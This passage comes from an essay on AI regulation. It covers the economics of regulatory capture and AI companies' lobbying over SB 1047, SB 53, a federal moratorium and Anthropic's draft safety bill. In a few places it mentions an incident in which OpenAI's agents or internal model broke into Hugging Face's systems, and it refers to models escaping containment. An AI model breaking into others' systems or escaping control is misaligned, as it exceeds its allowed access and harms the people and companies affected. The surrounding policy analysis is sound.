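Some of this burden is avoidable. Reviewers could start during training, examine the first model in a family thoroughly and look only at important changes in later ones. Congress could also treat a model as approved if the agency doesn't respond by a deadline. American merger law works in roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or sue. Such a deadline protects companies from a slow agency, but an agency with too few experts will let dangerous models through when time runs out.

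The effect of a delay also depends on where it falls. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and the government takes 90 days to review each one before release. If the company can train the next model during the review, each model reaches the public 90 days late, but the company still releases one every six months. Under Amodei's waiting period, the company can't use a new model to help build its successor until the wait is over, which could add up to 90 days to every generation, or nine months over three. Amodei intends this, to give people time to study each model before it helps create another.

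A legal delay is at least fairer than a voluntary one. When Anthropic postponed training its next model by six weeks or more, its competitors could carry on. A law would make all the American companies wait, so none would fall behind another by waiting, though it would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that the United States can slow those developers by restricting their access to advanced chips, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. He may be right, but his argument depends on how well those restrictions work.

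A review before release would also not have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release it. To prevent a similar break-in, evaluators would have to examine such models before the company gave them tools and a network to work in. That would delay the company's research as well as its products, and the delays would affect companies long before they affected customers.

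## How regulatory capture works and how to test for it

Large companies may benefit from a rule that small companies can hardly afford to follow, which gives the large ones a reason to ask for it. Critics of AI regulation often treat such a request as proof that the rule is bad. More than fifty years of economic research on regulatory capture justifies a good deal of suspicion, but it also shows that proving capture takes much more than finding a company that stands to gain.

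### What an industry can get from the government

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the idea that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. "As a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", he wrote, and works mainly for its benefit. A government can compel people in ways that no company can, and Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power:

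1. It can obtain a subsidy. American airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail.
2. It can keep out new competitors, for example through licences or import quotas.
3. It can hold back substitutes and promote products that go with its own. Butter producers would like the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
4. It can have the government fix prices, so that its members can't undercut one another.

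Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry, and he explained why it might prefer this to a cash subsidy. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, while a subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry. But refiners would have had to share the subsidy with every new company that entered the business.

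The oil quotas also show why voters put up with such arrangements. The $5 billion came to about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to justify spending a week studying oil policy. If 20 companies had shared the $2.5 billion equally, each would have gained $125 million a year, enough to pay for a great deal of lobbying. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes determined opponents of all ten, while few voters notice the refusal.

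Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where railroad journeys were long (so trucks were less of a threat), and where the roads were good. The first two patterns look like the result of a contest between interest groups, but the third could mean that states were protecting weak roads.

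His other test was less successful. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it had more members and if more of them lived in cities. He tested both predictions for 11 occupations. Only nine of the 22 results were statistically significant, though all nine matched his predictions. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment in ProMarket praises the article but says that "Stigler overclaims", above all in his famous sentence about industries acquiring regulation.

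### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, joined a White House council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. Many of the officials he met understood economics better than he had expected, and some companies were afraid he would get rid of the expensive rules he had assumed they hated.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors for a day. Yandle thought an industry does best when it can attach its interests to a widely shared public concern, because the public then sees only the concern.

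A campaigner who fears catastrophe and a large AI developer might likewise support the same licensing law. Yandle's theory is a good reason to read the details of that law closely, because the developer may have shaped them to its advantage. The theory doesn't show whether the campaigner's fears are justified, just as the bootleggers' profits don't show whether alcohol is harmful. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

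Similar alliances can form against rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by a former official, also applies the theory to deregulation. A company that wants to avoid paying for safety tests may end up on the same side as people who sincerely believe in free markets or open research.

### Capture through expertise

An industry can also influence officials without offering them anything. A 2014 book of studies on capture, edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, describes two ways this happens. In one chapter, Nolan McCarty argues that officials who regulate a complicated industry may depend on it for information, so their rules may favour the industry even if they are trying to serve the public. In another, James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials come to see the world as the industry does and believe that helping it is best for everyone.

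Frontier AI seems vulnerable to both. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so they can coordinate easily, and their staff know far more about those models than most officials do. Agencies often have to hire specialists from these companies, or they lose specialists to them later. Dickinson (2026) concludes in *Law Proofing the Future* that the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would mostly leave AI to the general law of injury, contract and crime, which applies to everyone and which no single industry wrote.

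Stigler's theory also gives a reason to expect that AI companies will find capture harder than the oil companies did. He thought an industry would struggle when its opponents were organised too. A rule that favoured the leading AI developers would hurt rival developers, their investors and perhaps the firms that sell them chips. These opponents have billions of dollars at stake and plenty of lobbyists, so the result may look more like the railroads' fight with the truckers than like the oil quotas. Ordinary users of AI, however, are about as unorganised as buyers of petrol.

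### The airlines

The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) is the usual example of a captured regulator. From 1938 to 1978, this federal agency decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Stigler wrote in 1971 that it had not allowed "a single new trunk line" (an airline that flew the main national routes) since its creation.

That claim is accurate. The board gave permanent rights to the 16 airlines already flying in 1938, then refused nearly a hundred applications for new service before it began to loosen its rules in the mid-1970s. Mergers meanwhile reduced the number of trunk airlines. But the board did license about two dozen local airlines in the 1940s to serve smaller towns, so people are wrong when they sometimes remember the claim as "no new airlines". The surviving local airlines eventually flew jets and competed with the trunk airlines on some routes. The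 board also tolerated charter companies, within limits.

By the 1970s it was fairly clear that passengers were paying for this protection. In 1975 the board let charter airlines compete with the regulated ones and let American Airlines cut fares by up to 45%. According to the Library of Congress (2022), the success of these trials encouraged Congress to pass the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended the board's control. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) finds "little reason to second-guess" that decision, but notes later problems with congestion and the market power of dominant airlines.

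Deregulation removed the controls on routes and fares but kept safety rules, such as the certification of new airliners. Congress could tell the two apart because the controls limited who could compete, while the safety rules limited the risk of accidents. An AI law that let only five named companies train frontier models would resemble the CAB's controls. A safety test open to any company would be more like aircraft certification, though a needlessly expensive test could also keep newcomers out.

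### Pressure to weaken rules

Stigler was mainly interested in industries that want more regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that an industry may also capture a regulator to get less regulation. In what they call corrosive capture, the regulator writes weaker rules than the public interest requires, or fails to enforce existing ones. They suspect that this is now considerably more common than the kind Stigler described, because so many modern rules concern health, safety and the environment, and cost companies money.

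One of their examples is relevant to the American dispute over state AI laws. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. Federal preemption can therefore remove protections as well as simplify them. Whether a particular preemption bill would remove them depends on what federal rule, if any, replaces the state laws.

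A weak rule can be useful to an industry. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the agency that supervised railroads. He wrote that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". An AI law that required companies to publish vague promises might appeal to them for the same reason. Scholars have often quoted Olney's letter as proof that the commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer expected.

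### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too readily. They define it as the repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. Say what the public interest is, clearly enough that others could show the account to be wrong.
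2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring this about, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive alone does not prove regulatory capture. If a man quarrels with his father a few days before the father is murdered, the police should question him, but no jury should convict him on that evidence.

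The table shows how the test applies to the airlines and to early radio. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and many scholars later assumed that existing stations had arranged this to keep competitors off the air.

| | **Airlines (CAB)** | **Radio (1927)** |
|---|---|---|
| **Public interest** | Affordable flights and open competition | Good reception at a reasonable cost |
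| **Shift towards the industry** | Clear: the board protected existing airlines and kept fares up | Doubtful: listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision |
| **Industry action and intent** | Existing airlines wanted protection, but their influence on later decisions is hard to prove | Virtually no evidence |

Moss and Carpenter's *Conclusion* to the book reports the finding about radio from a chapter by Moss and Jonathan Decker. Existing stations benefited from the decision not to widen the band, but almost everyone else also opposed widening it, because a wider band would have raised costs and might have made reception worse.

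Even the airline case does not quite prove capture. The Cato Institute reports that existing airlines welcomed the CAB's creation, and that one executive told Congress in 1938 that they wanted protection from "destructive competition". This is good evidence of what the airlines wanted, but Carpenter and Moss consider it unproven that their pressure caused the board's later decisions. Many people distrusted competition during the Depression, so the board may have been acting on a sincere but mistaken belief.

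If the most famous example barely passes, the standard may be too strict. Companies rarely write down that they intend to harm the public, and Carpenter and Moss admit that their approach may miss some real cases. But the third condition matters mostly to someone who wants to accuse an industry of wrongdoing. The cost to passengers was enough reason for Congress to abolish the controls without proving what the airlines had intended.

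The first condition is more of a problem for critics of AI regulation, because whether a testing requirement serves the public depends on how dangerous the models are. To someone who thinks AI is harmless, the requirement has costs and no benefits, so it looks like a favour to large companies, while someone who thinks AI is dangerous sees a worthwhile protection. Accusing a safety rule of being the product of capture therefore assumes a view of how dangerous AI is, so it would be circular to use that accusation to show that the danger is exaggerated.

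### "The incumbents want it, so it must be bad"

This inference runs together a company's motive for supporting a rule, the truth of its warnings, and the effect of the rule.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to give a company's warnings less weight, but it isn't evidence that they are false. Suppose someone puts the chance of a serious danger at 10%, and then a developer warns of it. If the developer would be twice as likely to issue the warning if the danger were real as if it weren't, the estimate should rise to about 18%. If the developer would say the same thing either way, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall only if companies are more likely to warn of dangers that don't exist than of real ones, which would be strange. Ignoring a company's word completely doesn't weaken the other evidence, including the British government's tests of AI hacking and the break-in that Hugging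 Face discovered on its own systems.

Motive is also a poor guide to a rule's effects. For example, federal rules limit cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking the government to change the limits once they had paid to comply. He presumed that they now valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or broad public support could also explain why the limits survived. Even if Viscusi was right about the firms, the limits may still have protected workers.

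Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman takes a position between these. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that rules that improve health or safety can still favour large firms. Proving that a medicine works is much easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones. The banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs also led many small banks to close. Peltzman's version seems the most useful for AI because it involves weighing a rule's harm to competition against its benefits.

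The inference also gives contradictory results when large companies disagree. If support from one established company proves that a rule is bad, then opposition from another ought to prove that it is good. It makes more sense to check whether the rule exempts small developers, whether a newcomer could realistically comply, who writes the tests, and whether passing them makes an accident less likely.

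### What a risk of capture justifies

Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture, where a rule does less good than it should but is still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off without it. The difference depends on whether the rule's benefits exceed its ordinary costs plus whatever is lost through the industry's influence. The figures below are invented.

| Per year | **Weak capture** | **Strong capture** |
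|---|---|---|
| Harm the rule prevents | $500 million | $500 million |
| Ordinary cost of the rule | $200 million | $200 million |
| Loss caused by capture, such as higher prices | $100 million | $400 million |
| Net result | $200 million gain | $100 million loss |

In the first case, repairing the rule would be better than abolishing it, because abolition would give up a rule worth $300 million a year before capture to avoid $100 million in losses from capture. In the second, the government should repair the rule if it can and otherwise remove it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, though their demanding standard of proof would make it hard to find. Where an industry has made a rule too weak to work, the remedy may be a stronger rule, since abolition would give the industry the rest of what it wanted.

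Their book describes many ways to limit an industry's influence. Several would suit AI:

- **Open procedure.** An agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments from anyone and explains its decision, and courts can overturn a rule that lacks evidence. This lets small developers and safety researchers see what large companies are asking for.
- **Separate regulators.** An industry finds it harder to win over several agencies than one. But a government with few AI specialists might spread them too thinly, which would make each agency more dependent on the companies.
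- **Independent expertise.** Agencies can train their own specialists, consult academics and appoint someone to argue against the prevailing view. Academics who receive money from AI companies may need to disclose it, because an industry can influence a profession as well as an agency.
- **Review of inaction.** The White House office that checks the costs and benefits of new rules could also ask agencies why they have failed to act. This would help most against corrosive capture, which often shows up as nothing happening.

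Funding also matters, because inspectors may go easy on developers that pay them. A compulsory fee, set by law and collected by the government, would reduce that temptation. It would also leave the evaluator less exposed to industry pressure than an annual budget vote by legislators whom the industry helps elect.

Dean Ball proposed another safeguard in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written before he joined OpenAI. He distrusts a single central regulator, partly for political reasons. Like the FRONTIER Act, his plan relies on competing private inspectors authorised by the government, but developers would volunteer for oversight. Those that did would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Competition would make it harder for the industry to capture the whole system at once. But protection from lawsuits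 is the sort of favour Stigler expected industries to seek, so the plan would work only if the government reliably shut down lenient inspectors.

None of these safeguards is certain to work, but organised industries do sometimes lose. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste sites over the chemical industry's strong objections. National news coverage of Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside buried chemical waste, had made the problem hard to ignore.

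Large companies will almost certainly have some influence on AI rules. That is a good reason for the safeguards above, but it isn't enough to support Dickinson's argument for relying on general law. To justify having no AI rules at all, he would have to show that the losses from capture would exceed the harm the rules prevented, and that better design couldn't reduce those losses enough. He would also have to count the harm that general law leaves uncovered, such as damage too large for a developer to pay for. Companies can try to influence the decision not to regulate, too, and when they succeed in blocking a rule, there is much less for anyone to inspect.

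## What AI companies have lobbied for

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", Pietsch reports. He was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had just described AI as a mysterious creature.

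If Sacks was right, Anthropic would have been asking for rules that hurt startups more than they hurt Anthropic. Much of what it and its competitors have asked for is public, and little of it would do that.

Clark replied that working with startups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and persuaded it of the importance of a federal standard. A week later, in a longer statement, Amodei complained of "inaccurate claims about Anthropic's policy stances" (Nolan). He argued that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, spares small companies. The argument about customers is only partly convincing, because Anthropic has no commercial reason to protect a startup that trains competing models. The investor Reid Hoffman, whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the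 good guys".

In 2024 states considered about 600 AI bills and enacted about 100, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Many state laws deal with issues such as misleading deepfakes and hiring discrimination. Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory to back SB 53, so it is partly responsible for that law, but it is hard to see how it could be principally responsible for the rest of the state "frenzy".

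### California's SB 1047

The first big test of what the companies wanted was SB 1047, the 2024 California bill that Jeremy Howard opposed. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and many startups opposed the bill. An OpenAI executive argued that it would slow progress. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that large parts of the industry fought "even this narrow regulatory intervention with all their might". *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) says that the AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for exceptions for open models throughout the bill. Elon Musk,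 who runs an AI company himself, supported the bill, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators made changes, including dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models and limiting the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of the science of testing models was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

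A company that wanted to use the law against startups would have little reason to ask for a weaker bill. Anthropic's requests fit better with a wish to avoid being sued, or with a sincere view that it was too early for detailed rules. Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, so he was worried about the companies the bill left out.

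California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, required less of developers, and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic said that other leading developers had adopted safety policies similar to its own, but that without a law they might cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. It also praised the bill's exemptions for startups.

An endorsement like this can still be self-interested. Suppose, using invented figures, that a law requires safety work costing $40 million a year. If Anthropic already does all of it and a large rival does only $10 million worth, the law adds nothing to Anthropic's costs and $30 million to the rival's. Anthropic would gain an advantage over the rival, and the public would also get the safety work it wanted. Anthropic would have the same motive whether or not the law was good. But the disadvantaged rival in this example is a large company, since SB 53 exempts startups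 from its main duties.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to promote the clause, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), summarising a Politico investigation. Their main argument, which Sam Altman has also made, is that complying with different state laws slows innovation and makes American companies less competitive (Duffy, 2025, *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*).

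The argument has some merit, especially for small companies that can't afford lawyers in every state. But the clause suspended state laws without adding federal safety rules to replace them. It also covered far more than rules for frontier models, and few such rules existed at the time. A law against discriminatory hiring software, for example, does little to make developers' safety duties inconsistent.

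Anthropic lobbied Congress to vote against the ten-year ban on state AI rules, and Amodei argued in public that it was too blunt. Albergotti reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the lobbying angered Trump's AI advisers, who had come to see the company as an obstacle. The state rules Anthropic favoured did not apply to small competitors, which weakens a possible reply from Sacks that the company opposed the ban because it hoped to use state rules against its competitors.

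On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Supporters had been negotiating a shorter ban with more exceptions, and when that deal collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the clause's leading advocate, voted to remove it. When Trump revived the idea in November, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called it "a subsidy to Big Tech", and hundreds of organisations wrote to Congress to oppose it.

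### Money in the 2026 elections

The moratorium's defeat moved the dispute into election campaigns. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future with about $100 million. It is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The early donation linked to OpenAI came personally from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, although ynet names OpenAI itself as a founder, along with Andreessen Horowitz. By February 2026 the committee planned to spend $125 million that year to elect supporters of lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

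On the other side, former congressman Brad Carson set up a network called Public First. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, and ynet puts Anthropic's eventual contributions to groups linked to the network at about $40 million.

| | **Lighter regulation** | **Stronger regulation** |
|---|---|---|
| **Main network** | Leading the Future | Public First |
| **Known donors** | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
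| **Spending in the midterms, both camps' groups** | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| **Spending on Alex Bores's primary** | $8 million | $19 million |

Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost his primary for Congress in June even though the groups supporting him spent more than twice as much as those opposing him. In November, Democrats won four Republican districts that the safety campaign had targeted, but they did well nationally and might have won some of those seats anyway.

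Counted spending by the lighter-regulation side was less than a quarter of what Leading the Future had planned to spend. Either the committee held back or the count omits some of its spending. The stronger-regulation side depended heavily on Anthropic, whose $40 million would have been about 90% of its groups' total if they had spent all of it on the midterms. A legislator who owes an election to those groups may find it hard to refuse Anthropic later, even when the company's interests differ from the public's.

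Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting data centre construction. This is an ordinary commercial aim, but an awkward one, because the campaign for AI regulation drew much of its support in November from voters who didn't want data centres near their homes.

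### Calls for national rules

OpenAI's position has changed more than Anthropic's. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. On 9 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported.

OpenAI may simply have learned from the break-in, but it also had much to gain from a national law if that law replaced stricter state ones. A company's response to particular state bills is therefore better evidence of what it wants than a general call for regulation. In Massachusetts, OpenAI objected to the AI provisions of a bill that Anthropic and several safety groups supported, and suggested that legislators consider a requirement like one in an Illinois bill (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts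 AI Safety Bill*). This looks like a dispute over how much to regulate, since Illinois has gone further than most states.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has reportedly opposed a national AI regulator. If Meta, one of the largest AI companies, expected to capture such an agency and use it against smaller rivals, it should have wanted one.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans, were working on a separate safety bill in September. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people following the bill considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. In October, Newsquawk relayed a Punchbowl report, based on unnamed sources, that disagreements with Anthropic had put the agreement on hold. This evidence is thin, and it doesn't show whether Anthropic thought the bill too strong or too weak. But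 if the report is accurate, one company was able to delay a bill that the Senate majority leader supported.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing privately to congressional offices, giving the public a chance to see what Anthropic considered a strong enough law.

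Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. The framework on which Anthropic based the bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which SB 53's revenue threshold misses. Nearly all startups would fall below both thresholds.

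Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, would regularly review each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided that the payment didn't depend on their findings. The government could stop a dangerous model only through the following steps:

1. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill reports it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
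2. The department decides whether the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Only three causes count: biological weapons, cyberattacks and a developer's loss of control over its model.
3. The department asks a federal court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and has to make its own case for doing so.
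4. A judge decides without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and must consider the harm that suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public.

A model that seemed likely to cause 30 deaths through a cyberattack on a hospital would not meet the threshold. A model about to enable $5 billion of ordinary fraud would not meet it either, because fraud isn't on the list of causes.

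The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including the main parts of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. State laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force (Stanciuc, 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

#### The criticism

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft bill. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the main complaints, most of which compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

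The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, whereas the draft sets no standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A rule against tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result wouldn't prevent this, because a developer that found an auditor too strict could hire a different one next time.

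Calvin also objects that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm done by blocking a model, but not the harm done by leaving it in use. The Commerce Department would presumably raise the harm of leaving it in use, since its whole case would rest on that, but the law wouldn't require the judge to consider it. The draft was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is under existing law.

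The draft would be difficult to strengthen later. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and because the draft would also override the state laws, only Congress could tighten the rules. This is a strange choice, given that Anthropic itself says AI is changing extremely fast.

Opinion on the draft was mixed. According to Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock called it "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with doing more than other frontier laboratories. He preferred its provisions on auditors' access to information to those of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim liked its rules on security and on models that escape containment. Bullock also defended the weak blocking power, arguing that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a stronger power. Anthropic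 had reason to worry about this, since the government had suspended its newest models for nearly three weeks in June.

Mowshowitz draws a harsher conclusion from the same facts. He thinks Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that the government will be unable to enforce them against everyone. He also suspects that the company wanted the override of state laws passed before Republicans lost control of Congress in January.

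#### The company's answer

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the draft translated the June framework for a few interested offices and left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He added that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass a safety law that doesn't also limit regulation.

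He conceded most on state laws. He said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He said the bar for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used", but defended a role for the courts as protection against abuse. He compared the procedure to how officials can act in urgent cases of workplace or chemical danger.

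Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, while losing control of a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He would let the government suspend a model first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. A rough calculation supports him. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a two-week suspension of everything it sells would cost about $770 million. That would be worth paying to avoid a $200 billion catastrophe if the chance of it happening in those two weeks were above about 0.4%. The calculation leaves out users' losses and the danger of political abuse, which are both reasons to keep the suspension short and hold the hearing quickly.

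Cimino defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by pointing out that they come from California law. But in that law, SB 53, they define the risks a company's safety plan must address, so a high threshold only means the plan covers fewer risks. In the draft, they limit when the government may step in. The draft also requires that the risk be imminent. A risk can be serious long before it is imminent, and once it is imminent, it may be too late for a court hearing.

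Cimino said the draft wouldn't replace the government's national security powers or export controls. But the text bars any other federal agency or officer from halting a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his second essay on pacing the frontier, which went well beyond the draft and addressed several of the complaints, including the one about state laws. But an essay is not binding, and the leak is a good reason to judge a company by the legal text it gives legislators.

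### What studies of AI lobbying have found

The episodes above involve a few famous companies. Researchers have tried to study the industry's influence more systematically, though much of it happens in private.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included a congressional staffer, academics and think tank members, but nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

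| **Channel** | **What it means** | **Interviews (of 17)** |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or otherwise influencing researchers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting information about models | 9 |
| Status | Using technical prestige to win deference | 7 |
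| Media capture | Influencing what the press reports | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that the industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because the cost of a single training run, possibly a billion dollars, already keeps small companies out. Another pointed out that AI companies had not yet made their products commercially successful, but that is no longer a reason to dismiss the idea of companies using policy this way.

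One former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company asks the government to write the company's existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them. SB 53 might have given Anthropic a similar motive. Still, most of the experts didn't think AI companies had already captured American policy. The researchers also note that some companies' accusations of capture seem self-serving.

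The study helps show how insiders see the problem, but 17 interviews can't measure how much influence the industry has. The experts also spoke before the fight over SB 1047 and before any of the election spending.

Yew and Judge examine how companies use the language of safety, through a qualitative analysis of documents and concepts. They argue that companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies but too "nascent" for binding law. Further research then makes the system look more scientific while it remains voluntary. They cite Amodei's remark about SB 1047 and a similar one that OpenAI made to the government in 2023.

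This is a good description of an argument that could delay regulation indefinitely. It doesn't show that the argument is wrong or insincere, and Yew and Judge say safety techniques may work even when they also help companies avoid oversight. A test can reveal a danger in one model without being consistent enough to write into a statute. The best way to tell whether a company is sincere is to see whether it ever decides the science has matured. Amodei called for compulsory testing in June 2026, which counts in his favour, although Anthropic's draft then left the content of the tests to evaluators who could certify themselves.

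In November 2026, University of Washington researchers published *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of the written comments that people send to federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They then used a language model to find every source each comment cited, and checked its output against comments they had annotated by hand.

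A study of public comments found no signs of information capture, in which companies overwhelm an agency with technical material that nobody else can match. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. University comments cited about eight times as many research articles as business comments did. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work, but when they did, they relied more on papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed.

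Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Companies may be leaving detailed legal argument to the associations that represent them, so a study that treats the two separately can understate what the industry contributes.

The study also measures only what commenters cited. An agency might ignore a comment with 50 footnotes and act on a short one from a company whose staff it knows. Tran and colleagues conclude that the industry probably doesn't capture regulators through comments alone, and point out that it has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Companies that call for "evidence-based" policy could still provide more evidence themselves.

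A third approach is to look for patterns in news coverage. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, analysed articles published around major international AI events. They found 27 patterns of corporate influence already known from industries such as tobacco and oil, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. But journalists report conflict and scandal more often than routine cooperation, so the articles can't show how common these patterns are or how often they succeed.

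### Protection from rivals or weaker rules?

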